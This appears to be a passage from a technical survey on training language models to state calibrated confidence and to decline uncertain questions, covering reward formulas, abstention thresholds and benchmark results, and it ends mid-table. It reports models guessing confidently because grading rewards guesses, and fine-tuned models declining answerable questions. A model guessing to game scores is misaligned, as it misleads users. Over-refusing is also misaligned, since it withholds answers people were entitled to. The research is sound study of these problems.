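Suppose a model has written an answer with a probability $p$ of being right and can now state any of several confidence values $c_i$. It gives each value a score $\eta_i$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities $\pi_i$. As shown earlier for the Brier score, the expected reward for writing $c_i$ is

$$u_i = -(c_i - p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

Training changes each score in proportion to its effect on the average reward, $\bar u = \sum_j \pi_j u_j$. That effect is

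$$\frac{\partial \bar u}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - \bar u)$$

The bracket measures how much better the value is than the model's current average. The factor in front is the probability that the model writes the value, so training barely reinforces an excellent value that the model almost never writes.

For example, suppose the answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model can write only "90%" or "30%". The expected reward is −0.57 for "90%" and −0.21 for "30%".

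| Probability of writing "30%" | Gradient for "30%" | Chance that "30%" appears in eight samples |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.090 | 99.6% |
| 10% | 0.032 | 57% |
| 1% | 0.004 | 8% |

The push away from "90%" is just as weak. When the model writes "90%" 99% of the time, the reward for "90%" is only slightly below the average reward.

The formula implies that progress is slow. With enough steps, "30%" would become more common and its gradient would grow, but these runs lasted only 160 steps. The formula also treats each answer separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them and could learn to write "30%" from other questions. The low variety that Wang and colleagues measured throughout training suggests that this happened too rarely to prevent the bunching.

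Bunching at high values is harmful because it leaves out the lower part of the scale. Having few values isn't harmful in itself, as with the eight levels of uncertainty phrases. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, a model that can write only 80%, 90% or 100% has an expected Brier penalty at least 0.25 higher than if it could write 30%.

### Widening the range before reinforcement learning

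CalibSFT, the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, is a round of supervised fine-tuning that makes low and middle values common before reinforcement learning begins. They sampled 50 responses to each of about 37,000 questions and gave each response the target

$$\text{target} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{success rate}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,y$$

where $y$ is again the outcome. If 30 of the 50 responses are right, the success rate is 0.6, so right answers get 0.8 and wrong ones get 0.3. The average target is (30 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.3)/50 = 0.6. A model that can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones should therefore still state 60%.

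The training target combines the success rate on a question with the label marking an answer right or wrong, two signals that other methods use separately. With equal weights, right answers get targets of at least 50% and wrong answers get targets of at most 50%. In a smaller experiment, equal weights gave an AUROC of 0.80 on mathematics after fine-tuning, compared with 0.73 for success rates alone and 0.68 for labels alone.

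The compromise introduces a bias. Suppose one recognizable type of solution to this question is right 90% of the time. The average target for those solutions is only about 75%, because half the weight goes to the question's overall success rate. Later training under RLCR can correct this, since the reward depends on whether each individual answer is correct.

Averaging alone left 61% of the targets at exactly 0 or 1, because the model got many questions right every time or wrong every time. Wang and colleagues therefore drew 349 examples for each of 100 target values. After fine-tuning, this balancing reduced the share of confidence statements at the two extremes from 76% to 14%. ECE improved slightly, from 0.164 to 0.142, while AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.80. The team made this comparison before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much of the final benefit comes from the wider spread.

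Wrong answers need low confidence targets, but training on the whole response could also teach the model to repeat its mistakes. Uncertainty distillation faced the same risk. CalibSFT trains the model on the reasoning and answer only when the answer is right, but always trains it on the stated confidence. It also averages the training loss over these two parts separately, so that a long solution doesn't outweigh the few tokens that state the confidence.

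The second precaution mattered more. When the model trained on every part of every response, separate averaging raised AUROC from 0.62 to 0.77. Leaving out the wrong reasoning raised it further to 0.80, but accuracy stayed at 58.5%, so training on wrong reasoning did not noticeably harm the model's mathematics in this experiment.

### What CalibSFT improved

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with five reinforcement-learning methods, with and without CalibSFT first. DCPO rewards the answer and the confidence separately, C3RL uses whole numbers from 0 to 9 for confidence, and CoCA has the model state its confidence before the answer. The table shows averages over eight mathematics tests and eight tests of other kinds of reasoning and knowledge.

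| Method | Maths: ECE | Other tests: ECE | Maths: AUROC | Other tests: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.312 → 0.182 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.169 → 0.143 | 0.240 → 0.189 | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.70 → 0.74 |
| CoCA | 0.200 → 0.185 | 0.241 → 0.189 | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| DCPO | 0.122 → 0.104 | 0.324 → 0.173 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| C3RL | 0.281 → 0.144 | 0.480 → 0.174 | 0.68 → 0.80 | 0.62 → 0.63 |

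ECE fell for the four methods other than RLCR, by between 0.014 and 0.137 on mathematics and by between 0.051 and 0.306 on the other tests. Average accuracy rose by a little over one percentage point on both groups of tests. RLCR's three most common confidence values now made up only 21% of its statements on mathematics.

The new confidence levels were still unreliable outside mathematics. If RLCR with CalibSFT had given the same answers on the other eight tests but always stated 50% confidence, its average ECE would have been 0.178, slightly better than its actual 0.182. On NQOpen, a set of factual questions, its ECE was still 0.31 after the improvement. The stated confidence still helped to rank answers, with an AUROC of 0.71.

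CalibSFT improved ECE in 61 of the 80 combinations of method and test. One exception was DCPO on DROP, a reading test. Without CalibSFT, DCPO had an ECE of just 0.023, because its usual confidence happened to be close to its accuracy. Adding CalibSFT raised the ECE to 0.136 but also raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.76.

Better discrimination helps when a system must keep its error rate below a limit. Wang and colleagues used half of the questions to choose a confidence cut-off that would, with 95% statistical assurance, keep errors among answered questions to at most 10%. On mathematics, RLCR could then answer 31% of the remaining questions without CalibSFT and 63% with it. Wang and colleagues raised the limit to 20% on the other tests, but none of the five methods could answer any questions without CalibSFT. With it, they could answer between 17% and 23%, compared with the 55% that a perfect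 ranking would allow.

CalibSFT needs no human labels, but it takes a lot of compute. Fine-tuning takes about 9 processor-hours, and sampling 50 responses per question takes about 147, more than the 127 for a 200-step RLCR run. Sampling ten responses per question would take about 32 processor-hours, and the same samples can be used for several reinforcement-learning methods.

### Reading confidence from two tokens

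CalibSFT still leaves the model to choose a number and write it. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, remove that choice. After the answer, their method, CREDO, looks at the scores $z_H$ and $z_L$ of two tokens reserved for this purpose and calculates

$$c = \frac{e^{z_H}}{e^{z_H} + e^{z_L}}$$

The confidence can take any value between 0 and 1. It resembles the self-evaluation score, which uses the probability of "true", but here the two tokens get their meaning entirely from training. The target again combines the answer's correctness with the success rate of its group, and the training penalty is the squared difference between this target and $c$.

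This readout is differentiable, so training can calculate exactly how a small change in the model's parameters would alter the confidence. If the confidence is 90% and the target is 30%, training lowers $z_H - z_L$ directly, even if the model has never sampled a value closer to 30%. This adjustment is weaker near the ends of the scale.

Removing sampling randomness would not by itself prevent the bunching. *ConfTuner*'s penalty already averages over every number the model might write, but its gradient for each number still contains the factor $\pi_i$. CREDO avoids this factor by adjusting one continuous quantity instead of choosing among separate numbers.

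The bunching also comes partly from how software reads the confidence. Fan and colleagues took a model trained only for correctness and replaced its written number with an average over the digits it might have written. AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.78 to 0.86 without further training, so the model's probabilities already contained information that was missing from the written number. ECE barely changed, from 0.199 to 0.192.

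In one training run, CREDO reached 75% accuracy on mathematics, with an ECE of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.93. Over three runs, RLCR averaged 68% accuracy, an ECE of 0.159 and an AUROC of 0.83. The readout doesn't explain the whole advantage, because CREDO also gives more weight to responses whose outcome differs from the model's confidence. Without this weighting, CREDO's accuracy was 72% and its AUROC was 0.90. CREDO gave users 372 distinct confidence levels at which to set a cut-off, compared with 15 for RLCR.

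CREDO lacks the main convenience of stated confidence, which is that users can read it in the model's text. The provider's software has to calculate the number and display it. Fan and colleagues also tested CREDO only on mathematics and code, with Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters.

### A second number for the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, keep confidence in the text but ask for two numbers after the answer. One is the model's confidence in its reasoning, $c_r$, and the other is its confidence in the answer, $c_a$. The reward starts with RLCR's and subtracts

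$$0.4\,(c_a - c_r)^2 \ \text{ after a right answer}, \qquad 0.15\,c_r^2 \ \text{ after a wrong one}$$

The first term discourages a large gap between the two numbers, and the second discourages high confidence in reasoning that led to a mistake. Together they are meant to make doubts about the reasoning lower confidence in the answer, but the reward doesn't check the reasoning itself. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states about 46% for the reasoning and 57% for the answer, whatever the quality of the steps. The reward is therefore not exactly proper, although the answer confidence that maximizes it in expectation is always less than 3 points too low.

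With Qwen3-8B, ECE on mathematics was nearly the same as RLCR's (0.15 against 0.16), while AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.83. On other subjects, ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.17 and AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.69. Accuracy was slightly higher in both cases. Discrimination improved less with Qwen2.5-7B, whose AUROC on other subjects was 0.54 under both methods.

In an ablation on Qwen2.5-7B, ECE on unfamiliar subjects was 0.20 without either extra term, 0.21 with only the term for right answers, and 0.15 with only the term for wrong answers. The term for wrong answers doesn't contain the answer confidence, so it can't directly reward a lower value. Perhaps learning to write low numbers for the reasoning also makes the model more likely to write them for the answer, which would reduce the bunching.

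To test whether the wider spread alone explained the improvement, Lee and Lee also shuffled this model's confidence values at random among its answers. ECE on unfamiliar subjects worsened from 0.16 to 0.19, so the values had some connection to the answers. But the shuffled values still roughly matched RLCR's 0.20. Much of a good ECE here can therefore come from stating suitable confidence levels overall, even if they aren't matched to individual answers.

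### Confidence before the answer

Some systems need an estimate before they spend computing time on a long solution, so that they can pass a difficult question to a stronger model. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) presents CoCA, in which the model states its confidence first. Training samples a group of responses to each question and rewards the confidence by its squared distance from the group's success rate:

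$$r_{\text{confidence}} = -(c - \text{success rate})^2$$

This reward affects only the confidence tokens, while a separate reward for correctness affects only the answer tokens.

CoCA states its confidence before answering, so the number can't depend on the answer. If 30 of 50 responses to a question are right, the best it can do is state 60% for all of them, even those with an obvious mistake. The loss was modest in tests by Wang and colleagues, where CoCA's AUROC was 0.02 to 0.03 below RLCR's without CalibSFT. Stating confidence first didn't prevent bunching either, as CoCA's three most common values made up 77% of its statements on mathematics.

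*CALIBER* keeps the early estimate and adds a later one. The target for the early estimate is the group's success rate, and the target for the later one is whether that particular answer was right. For example, a model could state 60% before it starts and lower this to 20% after writing two steps that conflict. The reward adds a squared-error term for each estimate to the usual reward for correctness. The researchers at Cohere Labs had trouble with optimization when they used all these rewards from the start, so they first trained the early estimate alone.

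On BigMathDigits, a mathematics test, their 7-billion-parameter model had the best Brier score and AUROC, and its ECE was 52.5% lower than that of the best method with a single confidence estimate. Its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best. A 30-billion-parameter model also had the lowest ECE, but its other scores were only competitive.

The drawbacks are a possible small loss of accuracy, a more complicated training schedule and two numbers that a user must not confuse. The model still samples both numbers as text, so a value that it rarely writes remains hard to learn in either position. CalibSFT improved both RLCR and CoCA, which suggests that similar preparation could help here.

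## Rewarding a model for declining to answer

When a model states its confidence, the user decides which answers are safe to use. Reinforcement learning can train the model to make that decision itself by assigning a separate reward to "I don't know". The rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions then determine how confident the model must be to answer, whereas in supervised "I don't know" training the experimenter sets this cut-off by sorting questions into known and unknown.

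### The break-even point

Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns $r$ and a wrong answer earns $-L$. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns $p - (1-p)L$ on average. Answering is better than abstaining when this exceeds $r$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{r + L}{1 + L}$$

| Reward for abstaining, *r* | Penalty, *L* | Answer when *p* is above | Average reward for answering at *p* = 60% |
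|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 0 | 3 | 75% | −0.6 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model should always guess. If it is 60% sure of an answer, it should give that answer when the penalty is 1 and decline when the penalty is 3.

In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) credits this rule to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a recognition system should reject an input. Ravikumar also notes that only the break-even point matters for ranking policies, because adding a constant to all three rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change the ranking. Penalizing wrong answers by 3 and giving nothing for abstaining therefore ranks policies the same way as giving no penalty and 0.75 for abstaining.

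The rule gives the best policy when the model has access to $p$. It provides an incentive to decline doubtful questions but doesn't identify them.

### Right-or-wrong grading

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues used the case with no penalty to explain why models keep producing plausible but false statements, known as hallucinations. They developed the argument further in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

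The argument starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, and some of these appear only once in the training text, perhaps in an obituary. In a simplified setting, the researchers prove that a model with calibrated probabilities will hallucinate at a rate close to or above the share of training facts that appeared exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appeared once, the model should get about 20% or more of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contained no errors.

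Later training could turn these mistakes into abstentions. But developers choose models and methods partly by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks score an abstention as zero, the same as a mistake. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular evaluations and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer mistakes because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

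The researchers propose open rubrics, which state the scoring rule in the question. A model can then guess when mistakes carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. Under open rubrics, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini.

They also tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple method of avoiding errors. The model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table shows average scores on SimpleQA without and with this method.

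| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Right minus wrong, told that mistakes cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the question didn't state the rule, the method lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 7 percentage points, but its wrong answers also fell, from 44% of questions to 14%.

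With open rubrics, the method improved every score, but the middle column is weaker evidence that it works. The instructions there tell the model never to abstain, so the researchers replaced the method with one that picks the better of two answers. The small gains in that column come from the second attempt, not from avoiding errors. With a penalty of 1, the original method helped even when the question didn't mention the penalty, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28, so the penalty alone is enough to make the method worthwhile. Stating the penalty also lets the model adjust its answers, which raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 without the method.

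Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the objection that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. A model could learn to follow scoring instructions in tests and still guess in ordinary use. Grading without stated rules is closer to real conditions, but then someone has to decide how harmful each kind of mistake is.

A system that never answers can also rank first. Ravikumar rescored published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024, subtracting 1 point for each wrong answer. The best, OpenAI's o1-preview, got 42.7% right and 48.1% wrong, for a score of −5.4, while declining everything would have scored 0. Ravikumar considers this result correct as a decision but useless as a measure of ability, and recommends publishing scores for a range of thresholds. A model scores higher than declining everything exactly when its accuracy on the questions it answers is above the threshold.

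The scoring also depends on the answer key. An estimated 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, and a model that sensibly declines to answer one of them scores lower than a model that gives the key's wrong answer. Abstention is also harder to reward in long answers, which can be partly right and have no single point at which the model should abstain.

Benchmarks also may not need to change, since AI companies have already improved abstention through training. Ravikumar replies that such training helps when a model has low confidence in its answer, but perhaps not when it is confident in a wrong one. This is a conjecture, and a stated penalty for wrong answers wouldn't solve that case by itself, because a model that wrongly estimates a 95% chance of being right should answer under almost any scoring rule.

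### Putting the penalty into training

*TruthRL* (2025) uses the penalty as a training reward, with 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1, and a group of eight responses to a question has two right answers, two abstentions and four wrong answers. The table gives each reward relative to the group's average.

| Response | Relative reward, correctness only | Relative reward, three-way |
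|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.75 | +1.25 |
| "I don't know" | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Wrong | −0.25 | −0.75 |

The three-way reward separates abstentions from mistakes, and it encourages abstentions here because only a third of the attempted answers were right. If four had been right and two wrong, the relative reward for an abstention would have been −0.25. The comparison therefore applies the break-even rule to the success rate among the attempts, without requiring the model to state a probability. *TruthRL* reports that abstention rose steadily during training on one group of questions and fell on another, which suggests that the model didn't just become more cautious overall.

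*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) makes the penalty for a wrong answer adjustable, in a method called Reinforced Hesitation. It suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which put the break-even points at 50% and 99%. A penalty of 0 gives ordinary correctness-only training. With the medical penalty, if a model is right 95% of the time on some type of question, answering gives an average reward of 0.95 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05. The model should decline all such questions unless it can discriminate well enough to pick out the answers that are more than 99% likely to be right.

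The method also requires the model to abstain sometimes during training. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent set of rewards: 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Answering therefore breaks even with abstaining when the probability of being right is τ. If every response in a group is an answer, raising τ lowers all the rewards by the same amount. Subtracting the group average cancels this change, so the model learns nothing about the threshold from that group. Confidence values that a model rarely writes have a similar problem.

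### What one small study found at four reward levels

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining but kept the reward at 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. They trained IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" as an option. The table cells show the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

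| Reward for abstaining | Break-even point | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The results agree in direction with the formula. With a reward of −0.5, the break-even point is 25%, which is the chance of guessing one of four options correctly, and neither model abstained. With a reward of 0.3, the break-even point is 65%, and Granite declined every question. This was close to the best Granite could do, although it looks like a failure of training, because a model that is right less than half the time has little to gain from answering at that threshold. Declining every question earned 0.30 per question. The version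 trained with a reward of 0, which answered about a fifth of the questions and got 71% of those right, would have earned about 0.32 under the same scoring.

Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards reduce wrong answers "without severe accuracy degradation". The Qwen results are less favourable. Training with a reward of 0.3 for declining reduced Qwen's wrong answers by 17.0 points and its right answers by 17.4 points. At the other three settings, the trained model earned a lower average reward than the untrained model would have, for example 0.29 instead of 0.38 when the reward for declining was 0. The test set had only about 100 questions, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

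On the MATH dataset of competition problems, the reward had no effect on abstention. Before training, Granite answered "I don't know" to 0.03% of questions. At that rate, only about one in 400 groups of eight responses would contain an abstention. After training with a reward of −0.25, the model got 66% right and 34% wrong, and never abstained.

The researchers next tried supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. In one version, they replaced a random 30% of the training answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, the model got 35% right and 26% wrong and declined 39%. They say this halved the errors while lowering accuracy by about 10 points, which is roughly true compared with the untrained model. But reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning raised accuracy to 66%. Compared with that model, the fine-tuned one had 31 points fewer right answers and only 8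 points fewer wrong ones.

Another version fine-tuned the model to say "I don't know" only on questions it had got wrong, as in *R-Tuning*. The model ended up with 21.3% right and 33.7% wrong, although this should have prepared it better than random abstentions. The researchers attribute the result to the high abstention rate after fine-tuning, about 60%, which reinforcement learning didn't correct. The abstentions also weren't very selective, since only 39% of the answers the model still gave were right, a lower share than when the untrained model answered nearly everything.

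### From one threshold to all of them

A fixed reward builds one level of caution into a model. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, wanted one model that could adjust to any threshold $t$ a user chose. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems. For each problem, they drew a threshold at random, stated it in the prompt, and set the penalty for a mistake at $t/(1-t)$, which puts the break-even point at $t$.

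The model's abstention rate hardly changed with the threshold in the prompt. It declined too many questions at a threshold of 0%, where it should always have answered, and still gave wrong answers at 100%. Wu and colleagues think that random thresholds made the training signal too noisy.

They then had the model state a confidence $q$, and a separate rule showed the answer if $q$ was at least $t$ and abstained otherwise. For each threshold, the reward was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $2t - 1$ for an abstention. The formula at the start of this section again gives a break-even point of $t$. The researchers averaged the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1, weighted equally, rather than drawing a threshold for each problem.

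An answer with confidence $q$ appears at every threshold up to $q$ and becomes an abstention above it. With $y$ again standing for the outcome, the average is

$$\int_0^q (2y - 1)\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t - 1)\,dt = 2qy - q^2 = y - (q - y)^2$$

This is the Brier reward used in RLCR. Rewarding a model for accurate confidence is therefore the same as rewarding it for good decisions about when to answer, averaged over users whose tolerance for error is unknown. A model that overstates its confidence answers some users who would have been better off with an abstention, and one that understates it withholds answers that some users would have wanted.

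Other assumptions about users lead to other proper scoring rules. Giving more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100% produces a version of the logarithmic score. Wu and colleagues keep the confidence slightly above 0% and slightly below 100%, and right and wrong answers both score 0 at the lowest permitted confidence. This avoids the incentive to make deliberate mistakes that the plain logarithmic score creates.

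They tested the models on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems.

| Source of confidence | AUROC | Brier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no training | 0.715 | 0.599 | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, correctness only | 0.786 | 0.518 | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, all thresholds equally likely | 0.902 | 0.161 | 39.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, more weight on extreme thresholds | 0.854 | 0.179 | 36.4% |
| Critic network | 0.881 | 0.141 | 38.7% |
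| GPT-5, no further training | 0.706 | 0.208 | 68.0% |

Training greatly improved the model's confidence estimates without lowering its accuracy. Wu and colleagues say that their small model surpasses frontier models in quantifying uncertainty, and GPT-5's AUROC was much lower. One of their main measures takes the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all confidence thresholds, and divides it by the ratio when the model answers everything. On this measure, abstaining when unsure improved the ratio by a factor of about 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 had far more right answers before abstaining, so it still gave about 2.6 right answers for every wrong one, compared with about 1.5 for the small model.

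The researchers also tested the model on SimpleQA, although it had trained only on mathematics. Its AUROC rose from 0.56 before training to 0.70 after, so some ability to rank answers carried over. Its calibration error was 0.46, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45 but well above Grok 4's 0.31, though the researchers describe it as on par with both. That error is very poor for a model that got only 6% of the questions right. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 50%, so a user with a cut-off of 40% could still have received many wrong answers.

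The same reward can also train a model to state its confidence in each step of a solution, even though only the final answer is graded. The reward uses the lowest of these confidences as the confidence in the whole response. Training this way raised the AUROC for individual steps from 0.62 to 0.79, with GPT-5 judging which steps were correct.

The critic network in the table is a second network that the training algorithm already uses to predict a response's reward, and it needed no confidence reward. Its prediction at the end of a response had a better Brier score on BeyondAIME than any of the stated confidences, but it was less well calibrated on SimpleQA than the confidence the model had learned to state. Using a separate component can therefore be a competitive alternative to changing the model's own behaviour.

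### A separate selector against a trained model

Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches with Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA. They used reinforcement learning to train the model to answer or abstain at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90% given in the prompt. Four variants differed in the size of the comparison groups, in whether each question appeared with one threshold or all three, and in whether the penalty changed with the threshold. They ran each variant with three random seeds.

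The two alternatives controlled whether the model's answers were shown, without changing the answers. One was a filter based on the model's self-evaluation score, calibrated on 500 held-out questions. The other was a learned selector, a copy of the model separately fine-tuned on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong to predict whether a given answer is right. It was calibrated the same way.

The researchers tested everything at thresholds of 65% and 85%, which the reinforcement-learning runs had not used. The score is the average reward across both thresholds, using the rewards of 1 − τ, −τ and 0 described above.

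| Method | TriviaQA: score | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among answered | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, threshold in prompt | −0.1412 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.2786 |
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 0.0091 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.0225 |
| Calibrated filter | 0.0242 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.0308 |
| Learned selector | 0.0425 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.0120 |
| Declining everything | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

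The selector beat the filter on TriviaQA by 0.018 (99% interval 0.010 to 0.026), and it did so with all three seeds. Fitting the filter's score to the same 8,000 labels didn't help, so the selector must have learned something from the questions and answers that the original score didn't contain. The selector's AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the filter.

None of the planned comparisons between reinforcement-learning variants showed a consistent gain. Every interval included zero, and the direction of the differences changed between seeds. But all four variants scored far above the untrained model with the same kind of prompt. In an earlier round of experiments, Qwen3-14B scored 0.167 higher on TriviaQA when trained with a penalty than when trained for correctness only.

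The best variant answered more questions than the filter, with slightly fewer errors among them, but it scored lower because it barely reacted to the threshold. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions it answered by only 2 points. Answers that are right about 78% of the time raise the score at the lower threshold but reduce it at the higher one. The filter answered 40% of the questions at 65% and only two of the 2,000 at 85%. Wu and colleagues had seen the same weak reaction to the threshold when they put thresholds in the prompt.

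The two approaches didn't have equal resources. The selector used 2,000 training questions, while each reinforcement-learning run used 504 and had no supervised preparation. But the three selector runs took only 1.9 hours in total, compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement-learning runs. Terven and colleagues say their results don't rule out teaching abstention through reinforcement learning.

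Automatic grading added some noise because it required an exact match with a listed answer. In a review of 150 responses, 40 that the program had marked wrong were right. Correcting those labels barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA.

On NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, every method did worse than declining every question. The selector still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79, but it had been calibrated on TriviaQA, and 43% of the answers it let through were wrong. As with many methods that train stated confidence, its ranking carried over to new questions better than its calibration did.

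A similar limit appears when models trained to abstain face questions that the available information doesn't answer. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, wrote 1,000 questions about the video game *Minecraft*. Of these, 300 concern features added to the game's wiki after the date of the copy the models could search. One asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides, but the available pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond. The correct response is to say that the information is missing.

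The researchers tested three models fine-tuned to abstain. One was Abstain-R1, a 3-billion-parameter model that Ravikumar groups with *TruthRL* and Reinforced Hesitation because its training also used a three-way reward. The others were two versions of Trust-Align. All three reported missing knowledge more often than the models they started from, but they also attempted fewer of the 700 answerable questions. Trust-Align's 3-billion-parameter version abstained correctly on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7%, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Other models correctly answered some of the questions it declined.

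Thakur and colleagues compared this tradeoff with the results of 40 other configurations, each a model with its reasoning mode on or off. For each share of answerable questions attempted, they found the highest rate of correct abstention among those configurations. The three fine-tuned models had rates at or near these maximums, and none clearly exceeded them. Abstain-R1 also used a different prompt template from its starting model, so the template may explain some of its change.

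## Whether trained models report their own knowledge or the question's difficulty

A model that declines the question about copper horse armour may have detected that it has no answer, or it may have learned that models usually get such obscure questions wrong. Stated confidence has the same two possible sources. On the own-knowledge account, training teaches a model to report something about its internal state, such as whether it can recall a particular fact. On the difficulty account, training teaches it which questions are hard for language models in general. Either could produce good calibration and a good AUROC on an ordinary test.

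The source of a model's confidence matters when the model knows things that other models don't. If a model is fine-tuned on a company's internal documents, confidence based on how hard questions are for models in general would be too low on the facts in those documents.

Only the own-knowledge account implies that a model can predict its own errors better than another model can. To test this, researchers can train two models, A and B, on the same record of A's right and wrong answers, compare their predictions, and then repeat the exercise with B's record. Let $S_{XY}$ be the AUROC of model X when it predicts which of model Y's answers are right. The average advantage of predicting oneself is

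$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(S_{AA} + S_{BB}) - (S_{AB} + S_{BA})\bigr]$$

If one model is the better predictor overall, or one model's errors are easier to predict, that effect is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels.

An advantage of zero would not rule out that A reports its own knowledge. Models trained on similar text can recall many of the same facts, so B could predict whether A can recall the capital of Palau by checking whether B can.

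### Predicting knowledge before answering

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate their chance of answering a question correctly before answering it. They called this estimate P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question. For each answer, they added a training example that labeled the question "known" if the answer was right and "unknown" if it was wrong. A question with 20 right answers therefore appeared 20 times as "known" and 10 times as "unknown", which taught the model its success rate. The estimate came from an extra output added to the model. They had also tried having the model write a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments.

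Their 52-billion-parameter model, trained on TriviaQA, had an AUROC of 0.86 on new questions from that dataset. Without further training, it had an AUROC of 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.61 on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, because it gave nearly every passage a low estimate. Training on four kinds of task, including LAMBADA, raised the LAMBADA figure to 0.85. If the model had learned to detect one general sign of knowledge, the trivia training should have transferred more evenly to the other tasks.

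P(IK) also changed with the information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the estimate rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. The estimate therefore depended on more than the question's wording. But the article makes the question easier for any model given it, so the result is consistent with P(IK) reflecting either the model's own knowledge or the question's difficulty.

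Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that a model might only be learning how hard a question is in general. To check, they compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different pretraining text. On the TriviaQA test set, only model A got 650 of the questions right, and only model B got another 826 right. A's average confidence was 46.3% on the first group and 40.8% on the second, while B's was 40.9% and 47.7%. Each model was more confident about the questions it alone got right, but only by 6 or 7 percentage points.

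Even this small difference has another possible explanation, because each model was trained on its own record. If model A is good at geography and model B at film, each could learn its strong subjects from the labels without using its internal state. The second experiment ruled this out by training both models on both records.

| Model trained as predictor | AUROC on A's record | AUROC on B's record |
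|---|---|---|
| A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

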